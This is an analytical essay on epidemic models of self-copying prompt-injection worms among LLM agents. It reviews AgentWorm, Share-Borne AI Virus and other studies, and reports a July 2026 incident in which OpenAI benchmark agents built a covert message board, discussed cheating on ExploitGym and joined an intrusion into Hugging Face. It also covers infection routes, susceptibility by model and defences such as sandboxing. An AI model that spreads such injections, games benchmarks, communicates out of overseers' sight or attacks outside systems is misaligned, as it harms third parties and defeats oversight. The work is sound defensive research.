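When researchers began to model infections among LLM agents in 2024, they had no record of a real outbreak to fit. They simulated outbreaks, or measured how often one agent infected another and calculated the spread from that. AgentWorm, which targets the OpenClaw platform, combines a large set of such measurements with an SIS projection for 40,000 agents. The projected endemic level is 95% to 97%, but it depends much more on the assumed values than on the measured ones.

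### Random pairs and e-mail assistants

*Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) simulated up to a million agents built on LLaVA-1.5, an open model that reads text and images. The infection was a specially altered image. In each round, the simulator randomly split the agents into questioners and answerers and paired them. The questioner chose an image from its album and sent it with a question, and the answerer saved the image in its own album.

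Let i be the share of agents that carry the image, q the chance that a carrier infects a healthy answerer, and γ the chance that a carrier loses the image in a given round. A pair consists of an infected questioner and a healthy answerer with probability i(1 − i). Since there is one pair for every two agents,

di/dt = q i (1 − i)/2 − γ i

This is the SIS equation with β = q/2. The infection persists if q is greater than 2γ, and the endemic level is 1 − 2γ/q.

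Gu and colleagues report that the theory fits their simulations. A close fit was almost guaranteed, because the equation assumes random pairing and the simulator pairs agents at random. With enough agents for chance variation to average out, the two could differ only if q or γ changed during the run. The fit therefore shows that the simulator works as intended, but it provides no evidence about real networks, where an agent may interact mostly with the same few others.

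To save computing time, the researchers started the million-agent run by giving the image to 1,024 agents instead of one. Almost all the others were infected within 27 to 31 rounds. On average, half the carriers ask questions in any round, so the number of carriers grows at most 1.5-fold per round. Starting from one carrier would have added about 17 rounds.

The failed simulations were more informative than the successful ones. Gu and colleagues counted an agent as infected only if it produced the exact harmful text they had chosen. In three failed runs with a less heavily altered image, this count rose slowly, collapsed or stayed low. The image was still spreading readily between agents, but many carriers no longer produced the text. Anyone fitting a model to the count would have mistaken a loss of symptoms for a loss of infectiousness.

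In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) used text instead of an image and paired GPT-4o agents at random in simulated towns. One infected agent infected a town of 10 in 4.7 turns and a town of 50 in about 10.7. They describe the growth as logistic and conclude that, relative to population size, the infection spreads more efficiently in larger populations. But any outbreak that begins exponentially takes fewer turns per agent in a larger population, because its duration rises roughly with the logarithm of the population.

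One variant of the text died out after about three turns because the agents' memory system ranked it as unimportant and retrieved other memories instead. The model and the pattern of contacts had not changed. The infection's spread therefore depended on how the agents' memory worked, which the logistic curve does not describe.

In *Here Comes The AI Worm*, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) studied a worm they called Morris II, which spreads between e-mail assistants. Each assistant stores incoming messages and retrieves some as background when it writes a reply. An infected assistant can infect a correspondent only if that person writes to it and, in replying, it retrieves the infected message and copies the infectious text into its answer. The contact rate c is therefore the rate of incoming mail.

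Retrieving more messages made the assistant more likely to include the infected one but less likely to copy its text exactly. With Google's Gemini Pro, an infected assistant infected a new one about once in every 10 to 20 e-mails when it retrieved 5 to 15 messages, once in 2 to 5 when it retrieved 20 to 30, and once in about 10 when it retrieved more. The researchers ran these tests on their own laptops with 50 e-mails from one author's account. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a later version used 2,000 messages from 20 employees of the energy company Enron, and in one configuration about one generated message in five infected a new assistant. These figures estimate q, but calculating a growth rate would also require knowing how much mail passes between people who use such assistants.

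### AgentWorm's measurements

Zhang and colleagues ran AgentWorm on unmodified copies of OpenClaw in a closed network. They first released the work in March 2026, and *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) cites it under its earlier title, *ClawWorm*. They tested five language models, three payloads and three routes of infection: a web page, an add-on package called a skill, and a direct message. They ran each combination 50 times, for a total of 2,250 trials.

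A trial succeeded if the victim met all three conditions for infection: it saved the text, carried out the payload after a restart, and passed the text on. The infected agent could make up to three attempts, each lasting up to eight conversational turns.

| Model | Success on first attempt | Success within three attempts | Text saved | Text passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
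| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| GLM-5 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.55 |

A separate test followed 90 infected agents through five restarts. At the end, all 90 still had the text in their configuration files, so none had corrected itself. These agents apparently all ran on Minimax-M2.5, the study's default model and the easiest to infect.

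Zhang and colleagues also let the infection pass along 90 chains of agents, each capped at five hops. The chains averaged 4.1 hops for web pages, 4.8 for skills and 3.0 for direct messages.

### From success rates to an endemic level

The projection assumes that each of 40,000 agents has five contacts per "interaction cycle" and that people clean 5% of infected agents per cycle. For Minimax-M2.5, q is the success rate of 0.84. One infected agent then infects cq = 5 × 0.84 = 4.2 others in its first cycle, so one infection becomes 5.2.

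Zhang and colleagues convert these figures into continuous rates. An infection that grows 5.2-fold in one cycle has a rate of ln 5.2, and a group of infected agents that shrinks to 95% of its size has a removal rate of −ln 0.95:

β = ln(1 + 5 × 0.84) = 1.65

γ = −ln(0.95) = 0.051

i = 1 − γ/β = 1 − 0.051/1.65 = 97%

The paper repeats the calculation for the other models and for a population in which people clean half the infected agents in every cycle. The first two rows below reproduce its results for the most and least easily infected models. The other two rows apply the same formula to lower success rates from the same trials.

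| Success rate used as q | Source | Endemic level, 5% cleaned | Endemic level, 50% cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | Minimax-M2.5, all trials | 97% | 58% |
| 0.40 | Kimi-K2.5, all trials | 95% | 37% |
| 0.22 | Kimi-K2.5, first attempt only | 93% | 7% |
| 0.16 | Lowest rate for any combination | 91% | 0% (dies out) |

With 5% cleaning, reducing the success rate from 0.84 to 0.16 lowers the endemic level by only six percentage points. The headline figure therefore depends little on the 2,250 trials and mainly on the assumption that an infected agent meets five others per cycle and stays infected for 20 cycles on average. With 50% cleaning, the endemic level depends heavily on the success rate and therefore on all the choices behind it.

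Zhang and colleagues also do not say how long a cycle lasts, so their projection cannot be converted into hours or days. They calculate that an outbreak among Minimax agents would approach its endemic level in seven to eight cycles, but elsewhere they put near-total saturation at about five. Five cycles is too few for an outbreak that starts from one agent. Even if infections grew 5.2-fold every cycle, they would reach only about 3,800 agents, less than a tenth of the population.

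### Five contacts, up to three attempts

Zhang and colleagues call five contacts a conservative number, but they did not measure how many other agents an OpenClaw agent meets. They also describe five as the average number of connections each agent has in a network, which is different from the number of new agents it meets per cycle. An agent that meets five new agents per cycle and stays infected for 20 cycles meets 100 others. If it instead keeps meeting the same five, and caught the infection from one of them, it can infect at most four others until someone cleans one of the five. The outbreak may then slow early, as outbreaks did when people exchanged floppy disks within small circles.

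Each "contact" in the projection can also take up to 24 conversational turns, because the success rates include up to three attempts of eight turns each. Five contacts per cycle could therefore take as many as 120 turns. If agents usually made only one attempt, the success rate for Kimi-K2.5 would be 0.22 instead of 0.40. With half the infected agents cleaned per cycle, that lower rate would reduce the endemic level from 37% to 7%.

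Repeated attempts are not independent either. The first attempt succeeded against GLM-5 in 48% of trials. Three independent attempts at that rate would succeed 86% of the time, but the measured rate was 56%. Many trials that failed once evidently had a poor chance of succeeding later. The SIS model gives a susceptible agent the same chance of infection at every contact, so it would overestimate the spread among agents that almost always refuse. Agents that run the same model may also accept or refuse the same text together, which an average success rate does not measure.

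The averages combine success rates that ranged from 16% to 98% across individual combinations of model, route and payload. GLM-5 was infected in 90% of trials through skills but in 39% through direct messages. A worm that used only one of these routes would spread through GLM-5 agents at that route's rate, not at the model's 56% average, and an attacker who knew the results would choose skills.

### Two meanings of R0

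The graphs in *AgentWorm* label cq as R0, which gives 4.2 for Minimax-M2.5 and 2.0 for Kimi-K2.5. The formula for the epidemic threshold uses β/γ, which gives 32 and 21 with 5% cleaning. Only β/γ is a reproduction number in the usual sense, since cq is the number of new infections per cycle.

Zhang and colleagues write that any R0 above 1 guarantees a self-sustaining exponential outbreak. For the number of new infections per cycle, 1 is generally the wrong threshold. If people clean a share x of infected agents per cycle, their formulas make the infection grow when

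cq > x/(1 − x)

With 5% cleaning, 0.053 new infections per agent per cycle are enough. With 60% cleaning, the infection dies out unless cq exceeds 1.5.

The threshold for β/γ is correct, but exceeding it does not guarantee an outbreak. In White's formula for PC viruses, 1 − γ/β is the probability that a single infection starts an outbreak. For a Kimi agent, that probability would be 37% if people cleaned half the infected agents in each cycle. It is lower if a few agents do most of the spreading, as in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, where 43% of the agents infected early enough to spread the text infected no one.

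The order of infection and cleaning within a cycle also matters. With one contact per cycle, 50% cleaning and the average success rate for all models, 0.63, the result depends on whether people can clean agents in the same cycle in which they catch the infection. If they can, the number of infected agents changes by a factor of (1 + 0.63) × 0.5, or 0.82, and the outbreak dies out, as Zhang and colleagues report. If new infections are safe from cleaning until the next cycle, the factor is 0.5 + 0.63, or 1.13, and the outbreak grows. For Kimi-K2.5 with five contacts, calculating cycle by cycle under this second assumption raises the endemic level from 37% to about 60%. With 5% cleaning, the order makes almost no difference.

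### What happens after several hops

The projection uses the same success rate for every infection, however many agents the text has already passed through. The relay tests support this assumption for web pages and skills, where agents pass on a link or recommend a package, so every victim receives the same file. The success rate per hop was 0.86 for web pages and 0.96 for skills, almost the same as the shares of Minimax agents that passed the text on in the main trials (0.87 and 0.97).

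The model has to write out the text again in a direct message. Instructions became vaguer when it did, and a command from a supposed coordinator could turn into a suggestion from a peer. The success rate per hop was only 0.74, although 99% of Minimax agents had passed the text on in the main trials. A rate of 0.74 with five contacts would still cause rapid growth. But the rate should keep falling if the text keeps deteriorating, and the rate after ten hops is unknown.

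Chains of five hops would account for much of the initial growth in the Minimax projection. An outbreak that grows 5.2-fold per cycle takes six or seven cycles to reach 40,000 agents, and by then a typical infection is about five hops from the first. To sustain the endemic level, however, the text must keep reinfecting cleaned agents indefinitely, through chains far longer than any in the tests.

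The SIS model leaves out a weakness of the stable routes. When a worm spreads through one web page, every copy depends on that page. If the host takes the page down, q falls to nearly zero for every infected agent at once, even though the agents remain infected. The same happens if a marketplace removes a skill that the worm spreads through.

### Carriers that do not act

The projection counts an infection as successful only if the victim carries out the payload, but an agent can spread the worm's text without doing so. Kimi-K2.5 often saved the text and then refused to act on it. It passed the text on in 55% of trials, but the projection uses the model's overall success rate of 40% for q and therefore understates the spread for this model.

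The difference is much larger when operators restrict the commands that an agent may run. In a test with four of the models, such restrictions stopped every payload, but 75% of the agents still saved the text and 70% passed it on, compared with 79% and 76% without the restrictions. Because every payload was stopped, the overall success rate fell to zero, and a projection using that rate would predict no spread. With q = 0.70, five contacts and 5% cleaning, the formula gives an endemic level of 97%.

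Zhang and colleagues call these agents "asymptomatic carriers" and warn that blocking payloads does not stop the worm from spreading. The carriers resemble the agents in *Agent Smith* that passed on the image without producing the harmful text. A defender who looks only for harmful actions would miss both. An epidemic model therefore needs to track separately whether an agent passes the content on and whether it acts on it.

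### What the evidence supports

The trials are good evidence that agents in OpenClaw's default configuration can infect one another without further help from an attacker, and that the five models differ widely in how easily this happens. The worm also doesn't depend on anything unique to OpenClaw. An adapted version that spread through skills succeeded in 57% of 60 trials on Hermes Agent, an independently developed framework, compared with 91% on OpenClaw by the same route and with the same model.

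The success rates are less certain as estimates for ordinary use. Zhang and colleagues expect slower spread and lower success per hop outside their test network, because other messages would compete for an agent's attention and people might notice a suspicious request. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* similarly says that its single-exposure tests measure susceptibility, and it leaves spread through a network to further experiments.

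The restart tests support the conclusion that infected agents do not recover by themselves, at least over a few sessions. Recovery would then depend on people or outside software. If agents meet new peers much more often than anyone cleans them, and q does not fall sharply after a few hops, the SIS model's prediction that the infection will become common is correct. The tests cannot show whether these conditions hold for the 40,000 OpenClaw agents.

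The threshold formula is more useful when solved for the number of contacts an outbreak needs. With a success rate of 0.40, the infection grows if agents meet more than 0.13 new peers per cycle when people clean 5% of infections, or more than 2.5 when people clean half. Operators could compare these figures with their own message logs, provided they measure contacts and cleaning over the same length of time.

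This calculation also shows a benefit of partial defences that is hard to see from the endemic level. Zhang and colleagues tested written instructions telling agents not to change their configuration when outsiders ask. The strictest version lowered the average success rate across four models from 0.65 to 0.37. With five contacts per cycle and 5% cleaning, the projected endemic level would fall only from 96% to 95%. With 50% cleaning, however, an outbreak would require 2.7 contacts per cycle instead of 1.5, so the instructions could prevent one among agents that meet two new peers per cycle.

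Running an agent's tools in a sandbox stopped the worm in every trial. This is the strongest result about defences, and it does not depend on the epidemic model. OpenClaw's sandbox is an isolated environment whose file changes disappear when the session ends, so the text never reached the real configuration file. None of the 82 public OpenClaw configuration files that Zhang and colleagues could read had sandboxing switched on. Those files are not a random sample of active agents, but they suggest that few operators use the setting.

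## Spread through shared files between personal assistants

AgentWorm's projection assumed that every agent meets five others per cycle. *Share-Borne AI Virus*, released in September 2026, simulated each contact individually, among assistants that cannot message each other. The infection spreads through ordinary files when an assistant reads an infected file, keeps the malicious content in its memory, and later writes it into a new file that another person's assistant reads. The simulation recorded every read and write, so the researchers could estimate which assistant infected which. This is rarely possible with records of real worms.

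### The simulated workflows

The main test used 36 simulated workflows in settings such as software engineering, healthcare operations and home life. Each workflow involved 3 to 12 people and lasted 10 to 20 time steps. Every person had an OpenClaw assistant with a private memory file. A fixed schedule determined when each person asked their assistant to read, write or edit a particular file, so the language models controlled only how the assistants carried out the requests. Each run began with one infected file, the seed. The researchers ran every workflow twice with each of four models, using the same model for all the assistants in a run.

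The malicious content consisted of a goal and instructions for passing it on. The goals ranged from a harmless preference for a brand of soft drink to repeatedly running the attacker's software. An assistant counted as goal-infected if its memory contained the goal, and as fully infected if its memory also kept enough of the instructions to spread the content. A separate language model assigned these labels, and a manual audit found no errors.

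The instructions also told the assistant to send each new file to an outside service run by the attacker. The service repaired any copying errors by inserting a clean copy of the malicious content, then returned the file.

| Model | Goal-infected | Fully infected | Runs reaching hop 4 | Adoption probability | Continuation per hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 32% | 24% | 0.69 | 0.71 |
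| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 37% | 44% | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 73% | 61% | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 71% | 76% | 1.00 | 0.98 |

Hop 1 is an infection from the seed, hop 2 is an infection from a file written by an assistant infected at hop 1, and so on. The models' ranking depends on how infection is defined. DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranks first for goal infection. It ranks slightly behind GPT-OSS-120B for full infection because it often kept the goal but reworded the instructions.

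Infected assistants did not recover by themselves. The researchers followed 1,473 of them for up to 15 time steps and found no measurable loss of the content from memory. The simulated users never removed it, so the assistants behaved like hosts in the SI model.

### Encounter and adoption

The researchers divided the risk from each read into two parts. The encounter probability is the chance that a file read by a clean assistant carries the malicious content. The adoption probability, q, is the chance that the assistant then adopts the goal. If these probabilities are 0.3 and 0.7, for example, 21% of reads by clean assistants lead to an infection.

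Adoption ranged from 0.69 to 1.00 across the four models, and encounter from only 0.18 to 0.55. The researchers conclude that exposure to infected files limits the spread more than resistance does. This is correct for a single read, but the encounter probability depends on how the assistants behave as well as how people share files. All four models worked through the same schedules, so the differences in encounter must come mainly from the assistants' behavior. An assistant that rejects the content writes no infected files, and even infected assistants often left the goal out of what they wrote. GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro included it in 83% to 86% of their files, and the other two models about half as often.

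The encounter probability also rises during an outbreak as infected files accumulate. Making assistants more resistant would lower this probability too, because they would produce fewer infected files. A low average encounter probability therefore doesn't show that restricting file sharing would work better than increasing resistance.

The adoption rate also varied, falling to about 0.55 for GPT-5.6 Luna and Kimi-K2.6 in the busiest workflows. In a later experiment, one Luna assistant read six infected file versions without adopting the goal. If each read had an independent 69% chance of causing adoption, six failures in a row would happen about once in 1,100 cases. Some assistants probably resist consistently, as GLM-5 agents seemed to in the AgentWorm trials.

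The infection rate also depended on the goal. When the researchers used only goals that would damage security, such as weakening a firewall, the share of goal-infected assistants fell from 38% to 27% for Luna but only from 98% to 91% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

### Chains cut off by the end of a run

A chain of infections can end because it reaches no new assistant or because the simulation ends. Counting both as the chain dying out would make the infection look less persistent than it is. The researchers therefore treated a chain as cut off, or censored, if every assistant was infected at the end or if the run ended within three time steps of the chain's latest hop. They counted all other chains as having died out.

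Let A be the number of times that chains advanced beyond their first hop, and D the number of chains that stopped. The estimated probability of continuing at each hop is

p = A / (A + D)

For Luna, p is 0.71, so half the surviving chains are lost every two hops. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, p is 0.98, which would mean losing half every 34 hops. But 65 of the 69 DeepSeek chains were censored, so the estimate depends on the four that stopped. Four more stops would have lowered p to about 0.96 and halved the 34 hops to 17. The data are much better evidence that DeepSeek chains rarely stopped within the simulation than they are for any forecast over dozens of hops.

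The limit of three time steps may also be too short. It covers 90% of the observed delays between hops, but the runs lasted only 10 to 20 steps, so the researchers could not observe long delays. Some chains counted as stopped might have resumed later, in which case the true values of p are higher, especially for Luna and Kimi. Limits of two or four steps changed the estimates by at most 0.04, but the researchers do not report results for much longer limits.

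The continuation probability also differs from q, because a chain continues if any assistant at its deepest hop infects another. If two assistants at that hop each have an independent 50% chance of doing so, the chain continues 75% of the time.

### Who infected whom

To study longer chains, the researchers built three workflows with 30 assistants and up to 60 time steps. They ran each workflow once per model, for 12 runs in total, starting each run from three infected seed files. They attributed each infection to the last file the assistant had read beforehand that either was a seed or came from an infected assistant.

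| Model | Infected in each run | R, infected by step 15 | R, infected in steps 16–30 | Dispersion k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 60–80% | 1.3 | 0.9 | over 1,000 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 77–97% | 2.1 | 0.4 | 0.37 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 90–100% | 1.6 | 0.6 | 1.18 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 90–100% | 1.6 | 0.7 | 0.62 |

The early values of R are all above 1, though far below the 21 to 32 that AgentWorm's assumptions imply. They apply only to these schedules, and the researchers designed the large workflows so that outbreaks would neither die out nor trivially reach every assistant.

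The later fall in R was partly inevitable. Each infected assistant has at most one source, so the average number of victims per infected assistant over a whole outbreak cannot exceed 1. Of the 318 infected assistants, 286 were not seeded, so the overall average was about 0.9. The 103 infected by step 15 averaged 1.66 victims, so the other 215 could have averaged only about 0.5.

Of the infected assistants, 53% infected nobody, while the most prolific 20% caused 69% of the transmissions. Some of this unevenness was due to chance. If all infected assistants had been equally likely to cause each infection, about 41% would still have infected nobody, and the top 20% would have caused about 53% of the transmissions. Some of the rest arose because assistants infected late had little time to infect others. But even among assistants infected by step 30, the top 20% caused 62% of the transmissions.

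The dispersion k measures this unevenness. In the fitted distribution, the number of victims per infected assistant has a variance of R + R²/k, so a small k means a few assistants cause most infections. The pooled estimate of k for the assistants was 0.79, compared with roughly 0.1 to 0.6 for SARS and COVID-19. With a k of 0.79 and an R of 1.66, a standard branching model predicts that an outbreak from one infected assistant would die out 64% of the time, compared with 33% if all assistants were equally infectious.

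The values for individual models are much less reliable. Luna and Kimi had similarly low rates of passing the goal on when they wrote files, yet they have the highest and lowest k. A single Kimi assistant infected 19 others, and without it Kimi's early R would be about 1.4 instead of 2.1.

The three assistants that infected the most others, with 19, 16 and 12 victims, were each the most widely read in their run, which suggests that their position mattered more than any difference in the model. Widely read assistants were not noticeably easier to infect. Among assistants with at least five tasks, 93% of the well-connected and 92% of the less connected eventually caught the infection.

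### Files that stay infectious

In one DeepSeek-V4-Pro run, a file written at step 5 directly infected 14 assistants over the next 41 steps. Including the infections that those assistants passed on, the file accounted for 22 of the run's 30 infections. It acted as a reservoir, a source outside the hosts that stays infectious whatever happens to its author. Most infections happened much sooner, and the median delay between a file being written and a reader being infected was three steps.

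A reservoir can also infect other assistants after one has read it and resisted. In another DeepSeek run, the first assistant to read one of the seed files never adopted the goal, but three others that read the same file later did. Those three and the assistants infected downstream of them accounted for 25 of the run's 28 infections.

Infected files also make it hard to tell when an outbreak is over. In one GPT-OSS-120B run, the lineage from one seed caused no new infections for 23 time steps, then spread to five more assistants. An observer who counted only new infections would have concluded during that gap that the lineage had died out.

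The researchers argue that resetting an assistant's memory would not end an outbreak, because the next infected file could reinfect it. They did not simulate resets, but the argument is plausible because the files are long-lived. Removing the most infectious file would probably not have prevented all 22 infections, because the researchers had designed the large workflows so that two to six independent files could reach each assistant.

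### Why growth looked linear

In the large runs, the number of infected assistants grew roughly linearly, by about one every two time steps. *Share-Borne AI Virus* attributes this in one place to limited encounters with infected files and in another to the shrinking pool of clean assistants. The fixed task schedule could also explain it.

A shrinking pool could be enough, because a logistic curve is hard to distinguish from a straight line in such a small population. Suppose 3 of 30 assistants are infected at the start and 12 at step 20, which is about the share that three of the models reached:

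| Time step | Infected, logistic curve | Infected, straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 6.4 | 7.6 |
| 20 | 12.0 | 12.3 |
| 30 | 18.6 | 16.9 |
| 40 | 24.0 | 21.5 |
| 54 | 28.0 | 28.0 |

The two never differ by more than three assistants, so an average over three runs per model provides little evidence for either.

The timing of individual infections is more informative, and it suggests that the infection spread about as fast as the schedule brought new assistants into the workflow. Nearly every infected assistant adopted the goal during its first task or soon after, and the correlation between the time of the first task and the time of infection was 0.96. If assistants had usually needed to read many clean files before encountering an infected one, infections would have come well after first tasks.

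The generation interval, the time from one infection to the next, supports this explanation. The 30 assistants handled about 190 tasks over 60 steps, or one task per assistant every nine or ten steps. The median generation interval was also nine or ten steps for every model, even though adoption differed between models.

Limited encounters with infected files did affect the final size of the outbreaks. Of the 42 assistants that never caught the infection, 25 had never read a file judged to be infected. The other 17 had read one without becoming infected, and 15 of them ran on Luna.

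Giving every assistant its first task within the first few steps could test the schedule explanation. If the schedule caused the linear growth, infections should then rise much faster at the start.

### Why network measures predicted little

The researchers compared the share of infected assistants in the 36 smaller workflows with nine measures, including the number of people, the average number of sharing partners and how tightly the partners were clustered. When they pooled the results from the four models, every correlation was between −0.05 and 0.07.

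The workflows were too similar to provide a strong test of whether network structure matters, so this result does not show that it is irrelevant. All the sharing networks were random and connected, with about half of all possible links present, and the seed could eventually reach everyone. None had hubs like those in Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani's theory. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the infection also reached nearly everyone in most workflows, which left little variation to explain.

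Pooling the results also hid differences between the models. GPT-OSS-120B spread the infection further in larger and better-connected workflows (correlations of 0.37 to 0.46), while Luna spread it less where assistants had more partners (−0.41). The researchers made many such comparisons and do not interpret these trends.

The measures also leave out the order of events. If Alice's assistant writes an infected report on Monday, a colleague who reads it on Tuesday is exposed, but one who read only the previous version on Sunday is safe, even though the two may look identical in a diagram of who shares files with whom. Among workflows with similar levels of activity, the infected share of assistants ranged from none to all for Luna and Kimi, so the outcome probably depended heavily on which files the first infected assistants wrote and who read them next.

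### What the simulation leaves out

The main results depend on the attacker's service remaining reachable. The researchers also tested a version without the service, using a different model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. This version fully infected 21% of assistants and reached a second hop in 30% of runs. Spread failed most often because infected assistants left the malicious content out of new files entirely. This happened with 32% of files at the first hop and about 65% at the second and third, though there were few files at the later hops. Since the model and the search effort also differed, comparing this version with the main results does not isolate the effect of the service.

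The infection rates also depend on how hard the researchers searched for an effective attack. They optimised the instructions separately for each model and stopped once the infection reached a second hop in more than half of the development runs. This took 109 test runs for GPT-OSS-120B but 4,002 for Luna. Luna's 57% second-hop rate in the final test therefore partly reflects where the search stopped. A mixed population of models might be harder to infect, but the researchers did not test whether instructions optimised for one model spread through others.

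The simulated users followed the schedule regardless of what their assistants wrote. Real users might delete a strange passage, stop sharing a file or warn a colleague. They might also share files more widely than the simulated users did.

The method of identifying sources is less of a problem. It relies on the order of reads, so it could misidentify the source if an assistant had read another infected file earlier. But 90% of the infected assistants that had not started with a seed had read no file judged to be infected before the one identified as their source. Where the judge had examined the source file, it found the file infected in 23 of 24 links.

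### Infection by conversation

*Mind Viruses* covers direct conversation between agents, which the shared-file simulation excludes. In one experiment, an infected agent had a short exchange with a clean one, and then both lost their chat history. Newly infected agents then met other clean agents, for up to ten hops. Because the researchers arranged every meeting, the infection rate p combines the chance that the infected agent passes the content on with the chance that its partner adopts it.

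For content that made agents carry out an action, p dropped slightly at the second hop and then stayed roughly constant. The researchers infer that the infection will tend to grow exponentially if each infected agent meets more than 1/p others. This is the same as the condition R0 > 1 if those other agents are uninfected and p stays the same.

The value of p depended on where an agent had stored the content. If it was in the file that OpenClaw-style agents load at the start of every session, the agent infected its next partner 55% of the time. If it was in another file, the rate was 17%. To keep the infection growing, an infected agent would have to meet about two others in the first case and six in the second. Most of the difference came from how often infected agents tried to pass the content on. Those with it in an ordinary file did not try in 68% of meetings, often because they overlooked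 or dismissed it. When they did try, they succeeded slightly more than half the time, compared with about 71% for agents that had it in the startup file.

Some infections kept spreading after losing their original message. When the researchers tried to spread ideologies, such as the belief that AI should dominate humans, later agents often passed on a milder or unrelated version. In the shared-file simulation, assistants more often kept the goal but lost the instructions for spreading it.

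A short warning about self-spreading ideas made agents almost completely immune. Some warned agents also persuaded infected partners to remove the content. A compartmental model would treat this removal as recovery through contact with an immune host, somewhat like the "kill signal" that Kephart and White added to their model of PC viruses.

The results also depended on direct conversation. When the agents had to spread the content through posts on a simulated social network, the same search method failed to produce an infection. Other posts diluted the message, and agents trusted it less. The researchers found several attempts to spread such content on Moltbook, a real social network for AI agents, but no evidence that any had spread very successfully.

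### Self-copying injections in OpenAI's training

OpenAI reported on 25 September 2026 that it had found prompt injections that copy themselves from one agent's output into another agent's input. The injections came from GPT-Red, an automated attacker. OpenAI describes GPT-Red as a model that sends a prompt, observes the target's response, and tries again.

OpenAI had made self-copying one of the attacker's goals, according to CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), so the injection had to make the target repeat it in an outgoing channel. *Share-Borne AI Virus* says these injections emerged during training, which could suggest that they arose spontaneously. The finding shows that an automated search can discover self-copying injections when given that goal, but not that they appear without it.

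OpenAI found the injections in June, during adversarial training of GPT-5.6. In the simplest case, an e-mail assistant included the injection in its reply, where another assistant could read it. Other cases involved files and a series of Slack messages. The target was GPT-5.4-mini in the e-mail and file cases and GPT-5.5 in the Slack case. Cross (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* that OpenAI saw no impact outside simulated tool calls. 杨 (2026) explains in *OpenAI 上线新站披露多起智能体失控事件* that OpenAI published the finding because the type of injection was new, not because of a real incident.

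These cases confirm that the basic step of transmission works on some of OpenAI's own models, but they don't show how often it succeeds. The success rate may already be changing. CBINEWS reports that OpenAI now trains future models against self-copying injections and expects them to be more resistant.

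## The July 2026 agent incident and unsafe behaviour without an attacker

Every infection described so far began with content that someone had built to spread or had trained a model to look for. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in an intrusion that nobody had asked for. An epidemic model might apply here, because agents can copy unsafe behaviour from one another. But agents that run the same model on similar tasks can also start behaving unsafely independently, for the same reason, and the number affected may rise in much the same way as if the behaviour had spread between them.

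### The incident

OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of how well they can exploit software flaws. Each agent had its own task and sandbox, without direct internet access. But the agents all installed software from the same internal store, and some discovered they could use it to leave each other messages.

According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used this unauthorised message board between 8 and 13 July and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Much of the discussion was about ways to cheat on the test. About 700 of the agents also joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mostly to try to learn how the test's scoring worked. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, describes the attack as an offshoot of the cheating.

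Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. According to Fortune (2026), the company later counted about 17,600 actions by the agents, most of which failed. About 95% of the agents ran an internal research model and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol. Their instructions covered only the benchmark, and many agents noted in their reasoning that Hugging Face was out of bounds.

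### Did the behaviour spread?

The best evidence for contagion is the timing of the attack. On 11 July, one agent found a way into part of Hugging Face's systems, and another reproduced it and posted the result. The share of agents on the board taking part in the attack then rose from about 20% to over 90%. METR calculated the final share from 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, so the arrival of new agents does not explain the rise.

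The post clearly spread knowledge of the method, but it is less clear whether the post also made agents willing to use it. Many had already spent days trying to cheat and may only have lacked the means. One agent said it continued both because its task was impossible and because its peers were already attacking.

The message board probably had more than one origin. On 6 July, after an outage, OpenAI replaced the software store, which erased the messages earlier agents had left there. By 8 July agents were exchanging messages again, on two boards that appeared about five hours apart. The agent that started the second board, which became the main one, did not know about the first.

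OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) traces this behaviour partly to training. Agents had occasionally improvised ways to communicate during training runs, and training had reinforced the habit. The internal model had trained while an earlier board existed, so the habit could have survived in its weights after the messages were gone. An epidemic model that tracks only infected contexts and files would leave out this route.

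The tasks were another common cause. The benchmark had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. On average, each came up more than 40 times as often as each of the other tasks. OpenAI also found that agents with a larger reasoning budget were more likely to join the board. That finding fits both a common cause and spread between agents, because an agent that works for longer has more time to look for shortcuts by itself and to come across other agents' messages.

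Nobody knows how many of the 700 agents would have attacked Hugging Face if they had never read about it. The idea could arise without the July board, since in May an agent in a training run reasoned that a missing file might be on Hugging Face and used a leaked login to look for it. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, but METR's data cover only those that used the board, so there is no comparison group of agents that never saw the messages. The investigators also did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, because that was outside the agreed scope of their work.

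Even if the messages caused most of the attacks, hundreds of agents could read the same post instead of infecting each other one at a time. The central-source model that Levy and colleagues used for malware from websites may therefore describe the first hours of the attack better than the SI model does. Later the attackers also recruited other agents and assigned them work, so the pressure to join probably grew with the number of attackers.

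### A model with spontaneous starts

*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, which Tencent's Zhuque Lab released in September 2026, proposes an epidemic model for incidents of this kind. Its hosts are agent sessions, so one language model can be in different states in different sessions at the same time:

- A susceptible session (S) has a clean context.
- An exposed session (E) has received unsafe content from another session but has not acted on it or passed it on.
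- An infected session (I) is following an unsafe course and can pass it on.
- A recovered session (R) has corrected itself, or an operator has isolated or reset it.

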